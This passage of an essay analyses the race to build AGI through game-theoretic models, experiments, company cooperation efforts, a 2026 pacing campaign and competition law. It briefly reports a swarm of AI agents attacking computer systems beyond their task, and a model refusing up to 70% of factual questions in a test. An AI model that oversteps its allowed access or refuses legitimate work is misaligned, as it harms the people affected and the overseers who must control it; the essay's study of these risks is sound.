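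The gap between public and private reasons was wider for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. When the companies announced the deal in July 2019, they spoke of building AGI whose economic benefits everyone would share. A month earlier, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training AI models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott's motive was defensive, like the one in Altman's 2015 email, but he was worried about Microsoft's competitive position, while Altman was worried about the world.

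Private documents can mislead too. Musk's lawyers chose the emails and notes that made OpenAI's founders look dishonest, and OpenAI published the ones that made Musk look power-hungry. Many of the published emails are partly redacted. Founders who expect a lawsuit may also write with a future judge in mind. The most trustworthy passages are those that embarrass their author, such as Brockman's note about lying, or that were written before there was anything to fight over, such as Altman's first message to Musk.

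People's sacrifices are often better evidence of their reasons than their statements. Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", AP reports. Saying so helped his case, but he and his co-founders had turned down Musk's terms on much the same grounds in 2017. That decision lost them their largest donor, although it also left them in charge.

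### Funders who held back

Companies rarely announce a decision not to build AGI, so there are fewer records of refusals. Apple is the clearest example of a company that could have paid for AGI development and mostly did not. It was among the five big research spenders of 2020, but its capital expenditure in its 2025 financial year was only about $13 billion. In January 2026 it announced that it would base its AI models on Google's Gemini, which it said was the most capable foundation. Apple treats AI as a feature of its devices, and buying that feature from a rival costs much less than competing at the frontier. We can infer little from Apple's restraint about whether its managers think AGI is dangerous.

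Some rich people object to the danger. Richard Branson, the founder of the Virgin group, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Others have paid for safety research. In January 2015, a few months before Altman wrote to him, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. He seems to have concluded within the year that he needed a laboratory as well.

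Musk had also tried a third approach, buying a small stake in a builder to watch it. He told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested in AI companies, including DeepMind, to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than to make money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent much of his fortune on reducing AI risk, also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. He wanted investors who cared about safety to have a voice inside the companies, and thought his money would displace that of people who cared less.

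Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, did something similar in 2017. It promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, up to a third of the nonprofit's gifts from donors other than Musk. In return, its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money, because a board seat would let it influence how OpenAI approached safety.

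A small stake gives a funder limited influence and helps the builder go faster. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In 2023 Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, was among the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, and she lost her seat when he returned. Tallinn told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he thought his strategy of investing in AI companies to make them safer had failed.

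## When does self-interest lead rivals to cooperate?

Fear of a rival made several of these funders go faster. But a selfish builder also has a reason to slow down, because an AGI disaster could ruin it along with everyone else. Economists and philosophers have modeled which reason is stronger, and they disagree about whether greater danger makes rivals more careful.

### Trading safety for speed

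*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Luck gives each team a capability between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so once a team has won, the risk depends only on that team's precautions.

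Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, even itself. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, by x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added x to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

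s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 1, two teams and full enmity, s is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. The table gives the risk in other cases, also with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
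| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger here because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger a great deal, particularly when there are only two.

When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, it will choose a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. Two teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, which is why the risk is 67%.

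These results depend on µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with haste. If µ is large, teams gain little by skimping on safety, so all the risks are lower. Extra teams can then even make the race safer if each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams and building trust between them, which is an argument for a joint project. But in their model, each team chooses a safety level once and cannot react to the others afterwards. The model also leaves out teams hostile enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success. By the formula above, such teams would take even fewer precautions.

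### Why a shared disaster might not deter

One might expect rivals to hold back if the disaster they risked were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Tan, who works on finance, considers the moment when either of two rivals could deploy an AGI. The one that deploys is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

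leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of the AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, S is the follower's share of the value, D is the harm that a disaster does to each rival, and I is the leader's investment.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines because a disaster hurts the rival that waited as much as the one that deployed. It cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than

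I / ((1 − 2S)π)

which doesn't depend on D at all. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the investment is 1, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each rival would lose 20 in a disaster. The rivals will rush to deploy once V reaches 1.25, although deploying brings an expected gain only when V is above 6.25. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If V is 4, for example, the leader can expect to lose 1.8 and the follower to lose 4, so each would rather lead. If a disaster were ten times worse, the rivals would still rush at 1.25, but deploying would bring an expected gain only above 51.25, so they would deploy at an expected loss over a wider range.

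A builder that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and the rival's at 70%, going first cuts the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. With D = 20, this is worth 2, so the builder would spend 1 to deploy first even if the AGI had no commercial value. A greater danger would give it more reason to hurry. Altman's wish in 2015 for someone other than Google to build AGI first followed similar reasoning.

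Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A country that does not launch a nuclear attack can hope to preserve the peace, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the more the country has to gain by waiting. In the AGI model, waiting does not protect a country in this way, because its rival deploys anyway.

### When does slowing down pay?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (as fast as possible) and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, disaster strikes at a hazard rate λ and permanently ends both firms' profits. Progress at full speed makes a firm's own profit grow at a rate α and its rival's profit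 shrink at a smaller rate β.

The firms can both race at full speed for ever, or they can both go at speed g, so that AI never outruns safety. Fudenberg and Koh call the second pattern pacing. Two firms that start level, with their AI just within the safe limit, do at least as well by pacing as by racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. Racing makes both firms advance faster by 1 − g, and each step they take together raises profits by α − β. Pacing pays more than racing when the danger outweighs this growth.

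The table uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. It assumes the hazard is constant once AI is beyond the safe limit. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's starting profit.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

The outcome changes at hazard rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time, and the unit can be any length. If it is 30 years, the discount rate is 10% a year and the two cutoffs are yearly disaster risks of about 1.7% and 3.3%.

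Above the higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, a firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the leader's own AI creates the danger. Between the cutoffs, the leader gains only if its rival slows down in response, so the two can be stuck in a race that neither wants. In an example with an average hazard equivalent to 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader who slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a loss of 1.5%. Two level firms would each gain 16% if both slowed down.

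Firms can escape this more easily when safety research is faster, because pacing then slows them less. If g were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. But if AI is already far ahead of safety research, firms may have to give up so much while waiting for it to catch up that they keep racing, even if they would have paced had the gap been smaller.

AI companies also have stronger models than the ones they have released, which gives them a chance to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm can race in secret for that long and then reveal a lead that the rival cannot undo. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers in the table and a 30-year unit, firms could tolerate a delay of about 18 years at a hazard of 0.9, but only about two and a half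 years at a hazard of 0.6. The exact figures mean little because the inputs are invented, but they show that firms need to detect cheating much sooner when the danger only just justifies pacing. With any delay, a race is also a possible outcome, however great the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about internal models, while *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information usually makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once, so news of a close rival can only lead them to take fewer. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed later, so they can also use the news to punish cheating, and the threat of punishment discourages it.

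### Why do the models disagree about danger?

Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's both assume that a disaster would hurt both rivals. Danger deters in one and not in the other because they differ in what a rival achieves by waiting. In Tan's model, deployment is a single irreversible step, and the follower's payoff assumes that the leader has already taken it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can pause, see whether the other firm does the same, and start again if it does not.

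A greater danger does deter rivals from deploying, as long as each sees some chance that the other will wait. Suppose we change Tan's example so that each rival thinks the other will wait with probability p, and both get 0 if both wait. With V at 4, deploying still has an expected value of −1.8, while waiting is now worth −4 × (1 − p), which is better if p is above 55%. If a disaster were ten times worse, waiting would be better whenever p was above 5.5%. Tan's result holds only when p is close to zero.

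Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied the choice that rivals face before a race begins. According to Tan, they start with a prisoner's dilemma and find that it becomes a coordination game, much like the stag hunt, once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Mutual restraint is then stable. Tan replies that the AGI race has already begun, so a builder should expect its opponent to speed up no matter what the builder does.

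Which model is more realistic probably depends on how close the rivals are to AGI. For most of its development, AI improves in steps that competitors can see, and a company that slows down for a month can speed up again, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. But the race in their model never ends. A builder that thinks its rival is weeks away from a decisive strategic advantage may believe any response would come too late, in which case Tan's comparison applies. Tan also expects monitoring to calm a race early on and lead to a sprint near the end, so rivals that want to cooperate have a good reason to start early.

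### Five conditions for cooperation

Companies usually have selfish reasons to make safe products, since customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why these incentives may be too weak for AI. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, and even its developer may not know. Many of the people the model harms may never have bought it. A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, and it may be able to avoid strict regulation by moving abroad. Rivals may therefore need to agree to take more care.

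They list five conditions that make this more likely: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. Each corresponds to one part of the choice in a two-player game. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, a company that expects its rival to cooperate with probability p should cooperate too if

p × R + (1 − p) × S > p × T + (1 − p) × P

S is now the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The examples in the table also draw on the race models.

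| Condition | Meaning | What strengthens it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p is high | Kept promises, openness about internal models | Secrecy, claims that a race is inevitable |
| Shared upside | R is high | Joint research, shared profits | A prize that only one builder can enjoy |
| Low exposure | S is not too bad | Early warning of cheating, an easy way to catch up | A rival that could turn a short lead into permanent control |
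| Low advantage | T is low | Penalties for unsafe deployment, benefits from entering later | Patents, scarce chips and staff, sudden jumps in capability |
| Shared downside | P is low | Evidence that a careless race would harm every builder | Belief that only the loser would suffer |

None of the conditions has to be met in full, because one can make up for another. If R is 3, T is 2.5, P is 1 and S is 0, a company should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is more than two-thirds. If better monitoring raised S to 0.5, that chance would only have to be more than half.

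The fourth condition may be easier to meet than people in AI companies think. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that in many industries companies do better by entering later, once they can copy the first product and see what customers want. They also doubt that an AI race must have a finish line. If companies instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, a company with a large lead has little reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

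### Is racing in anyone's interest?

Supporters of racing often treat a contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept most of these supporters' assumptions but argue that racing is a mistake even for the country most likely to win. They define racing as letting the wish to reach AGI first guide most decisions about AI.

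They argue first that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Besides misaligned AI, they list deliberate misuse, a preventive war by the country that is losing, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical work on alignment addresses only misalignment. The other dangers need laws, treaties and time for societies to adjust, and a country cannot speed these up much by building better AI. Racing also weakens the technical work, because if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them.

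They then question whether leading in AI would let a country dominate its rivals. It may need to be many steps ahead to do so, and a rival can narrow the gap by stealing a model, copying it through its public service or sabotaging the leader's data centres. If progress became explosive, the leading country might lose control of its own AI and so have no advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the effect on a country's payoffs in three steps. They intend the numbers mainly to show how the outcomes rank.

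| Outcome for one country | Racing supporters' view | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of numbers is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last column, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, and it is the better one if the country has even a slight suspicion that its rival will race.

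This gives supporters of racing their best reply, that the other side will race whatever one does. Most of the danger will then exist anyway, and a country that holds back only adds the risk of being dominated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race, but they answer that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. On their numbers, a country should hold back if doing so would cut the chance that its rival races by more than a third. They also suggest that extinction may be worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, in which case a country should hold back even if its rival does not.

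The argument therefore depends on how much influence rivals have over each other. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reasonably say that no race between governments was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and many leading models were open for anyone to copy. That claim is less convincing for companies, whose managers have cited their rivals' progress, openly or privately, as a reason to spend more. But a company that speeds up because of a competitor has shown that competitors can influence it, so it may also slow down if they do. The supporters' reply is strongest when a rival works in secret or has already committed itself.

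### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes two ways to make rivals less eager to deploy first. One is liability, a penalty that falls on the leader but not the follower. In the example with V thresholds of 1.25 and 6.25, a penalty of 40 for an AGI that goes wrong would raise the first threshold to 11.25, the value at which deployment stops being a loss for the two rivals combined. The penalty has to be twice D because a disaster harms both of them.

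No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after the worst kind nobody would be left to collect the money. Tan accepts this and suggests that builders pay a smaller deposit in advance, which they would lose if they deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate. This could deter some reckless deployments, but Tan's formula is only a rough guide to how large the deposit should be, because it assumes that builders pay the penalty only when the AGI fails. Under the deposit scheme, a builder who skipped the certificate would lose the money even if nothing went wrong.

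The other remedy is to share the prize. A company could sign a windfall clause, which is a promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In the same example, rivals stop deploying at an expected loss if the follower receives at least four-ninths (about 44%) of the value. Smaller shares help much less. A 10% share raises the first threshold only from 1.25 to 1.56, and a 30% share raises it to about 3.1.

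The winner would therefore have to give up almost half of the most valuable invention in history, possibly when nobody could force it to. OpenAI's founders faced the same difficulty when Musk said he would give up control later. A promise to share is more credible if rivals own parts of each other, or of a joint project, before anyone has won.

Both remedies need an authority that can enforce them. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary scheme instead. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to other people. In Kapelko's scheme, an independent body would find pairs of laboratories that could gain by sharing computers, data or research results, and arrange the legal terms. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research.

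Laboratories would pay someone to arrange a deal between them if the fee was less than both their gain from working together and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Suppose two projects are each worth 10 and joint work would make each worth 10% more, a total gain of 2. The deal would also bring AGI closer, leaving less time for safety research. Suppose it brought AGI 0.4 years closer, each year of safety research raised the chance of success by 4 percentage points, and a disaster meant a loss of 20. The extra expected harm would be 0.4 × 0.04 × 20, or 0.32. A fee equal to that harm would leave the laboratories with most of their gain.

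But if a disaster would cost 2,000, the fee should be 32, and no laboratory would pay that for a gain of 2. A voluntary scheme could therefore fail when the danger is greatest, unless the body charged less than the harm its deals caused. Kapelko also points out that some alignment research makes AI more capable, since a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product. If the fund paid for too much such work, each new deal would speed up the race more than it improved safety.

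### How do people play the race?

All these models assume that builders calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The experiment paired people recruited online as competing companies, and 340 finished. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

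A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players chose Unsafe in about 56% of the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. After seeing the first results, Fernández Domingos and Han added a version with a maximum risk of 10%. Players seem to have chosen Unsafe somewhat more often in that version, although one figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

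The rules help explain why people kept taking risks. Two players who always chose Safe could each expect 59 points in a race of nine rounds. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player could expect about 99 points, by winning the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum risk was 90%. The best response to a careful rival was therefore to be slightly less careful. But if both always chose Unsafe at that maximum risk, each could expect only about 7 points.

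A rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about twice as high if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Both findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned.

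The experiment does not settle the main disagreement between the models, because a setback hurt only the winner. It also had no participants working without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Participants tended to answer a rival's choice in kind, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that builders respond to one another. This habit can support either cooperation or a race, depending on how the first few rounds go.

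Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Each model tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while people used all eleven patterns the researchers identified.

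Races with three to five players showed no simple effect from adding competitors. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), but it took more risks when leading if the prompt gave it a large appetite for risk.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. Telling a different story around the same rules changed how often it chose Unsafe by up to 34 percentage points. The researchers did not run this full check on the seven models, so the results for those models show how each responded to a particular prompt. They are poor evidence of how careful a model would be if a company asked it for advice in a real race.

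## What happened when AI companies tried to cooperate?

Rival AI builders who fear a shared disaster have a reason to merge, share their safety work or slow down together. The leading companies have promised or attempted all three since 2018. They have done the most to share safety work, which requires little sacrifice. As of December 2026, they had not publicly agreed to any limit on how fast they would develop AI.

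### Merging

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

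OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with acceptable values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A laboratory that expects to join the winner has less to lose by coming second, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was close enough and whether its values were acceptable. OpenAI's founders had feared that the head of DeepMind would create an "AGI dictatorship", so they would probably not have helped the rival that was then most likely to win. The trigger also works badly in a close race. If OpenAI thought that it and a competitor each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, the competitor would pass the numerical test, but OpenAI could argue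 that the competitor was not ahead.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 left the promise out (Euronews, 2026). Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that no one has the ring. This is also an argument against merging, which would leave fewer organisations in control. The 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company does not seem to have formally withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

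OpenAI and Anthropic briefly discussed a merger in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The Information and Reuters reported that the board asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to replace Altman and to consider combining the companies, and that he declined both offers. Ilya Sutskever, who was on the board, told Musk's lawyers under oath in 2025 that he did not know which company had approached the other. He said that he had opposed the merger, while other directors were more open to it, and recalled that the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

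Investors would have been an obstacle to a merger, since Anthropic had just agreed to take billions from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI's main backer was Microsoft, which competes with both. The talks also had little to do with OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's directors were looking for a new chief executive in an emergency, and nobody has reported that they thought Anthropic was about to build AGI. OpenAI's staff and investors got Altman reinstated within days, and they could probably have blocked a merger too.

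### Sharing safety work

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit for joint work on safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities, and it helped set up a fund of just over $10 million for outside safety research. OpenAI alone spent about 700 times that amount on computing in 2024.

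In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement that may matter more than the fund. They agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats from outsiders and worrying new capabilities. If one company discovers a trick that makes models help with a biological weapon, the others can check whether it works on theirs. The company that shares the discovery loses little and also benefits, because a disaster caused by one model would probably bring strict regulation for everyone.

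OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer and tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic's researchers found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better on most tests. OpenAI's researchers found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but got more wrong.

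Both companies published the results, including the embarrassing ones. But they tested only models that customers could already use, so neither learned what the other was building. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms, which ban customers from using Claude to develop competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the testing.

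### The campaign to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Fudenberg and Koh later put the number at more than 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

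Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. But if the signatories meant what they wrote, it is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side would keep to a joint slowdown if it could trust the others to do the same. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

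Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

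He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in support. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also promised to let in outside evaluators. He said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

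In November Amodei turned to Congress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the frontier advances. One limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei still opposed a general pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company has shaped the rules to suit itself.

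### What have the companies agreed?

The main agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties.

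| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies have made a voluntary commitment |
| Regular meetings on safety standards | The same six have agreed to hold them |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic has started; OpenAI has promised to follow |
| A limit on the speed of development | No public agreement |
| A federal law on pacing | Amodei has published an outline |

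Zuckerberg could sign the accord while opposing a slowdown because the accord does not require one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Even supporters of pacing have not settled what it would involve. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" or how anyone would enforce it. A limit on computing power, a compulsory wait between models and a required safety test would each slow some companies more than others. Rivals could easily endorse the general idea in September because none of them had to accept a particular version.

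### What does competition law allow?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that loses a private lawsuit must pay three times the damage it caused, so even a small risk of losing can discourage its lawyers from approving an agreement.

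Authorities have previously acted against companies for agreeing to hold back a technology. American carmakers settled a federal case in 1969 over claims that they had jointly delayed pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing, with Daimler, not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike pollution controls, which protect the public, the technology AI companies would hold back may endanger it. But American courts may not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures.

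The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a slowdown. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, a company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and tells the other companies, which pause work on similar models until they can meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A binding promise carries more legal risk, but it would give each company more confidence that the others would stop.

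Six days after Amodei's September essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would leave customers with less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also cite the employees' letter as evidence that the coordination began months earlier. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

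The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether there was an agreement. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed a proposal but did not set a speed. The lawsuit may still make the companies reluctant to hold the private talks needed to set one.

Amodei asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. Altman said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption from competition law. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debate whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Another Lawfare article suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reinstate and update their guidance to clarify that they would judge good-faith safety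 research by the rule of reason.

After companies formed MCC, a Texas research consortium, in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The act guaranteed that courts would judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it let the ventures limit the damages they might owe. But it would be hard to extend these protections to companies that agree to do less research. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement to limit the speed of development, but not a good reason to avoid sharing safety tests.

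### Secrecy, staff and investors

A legal agreement would still be hard to trust. AI companies keep their strongest systems to themselves for a time, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile. Outsiders can also learn about problems late. Months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers, the company's executives had dismissed safety warnings from insiders. The New York Times revealed this only on the day of the White House accord, according to Basu.

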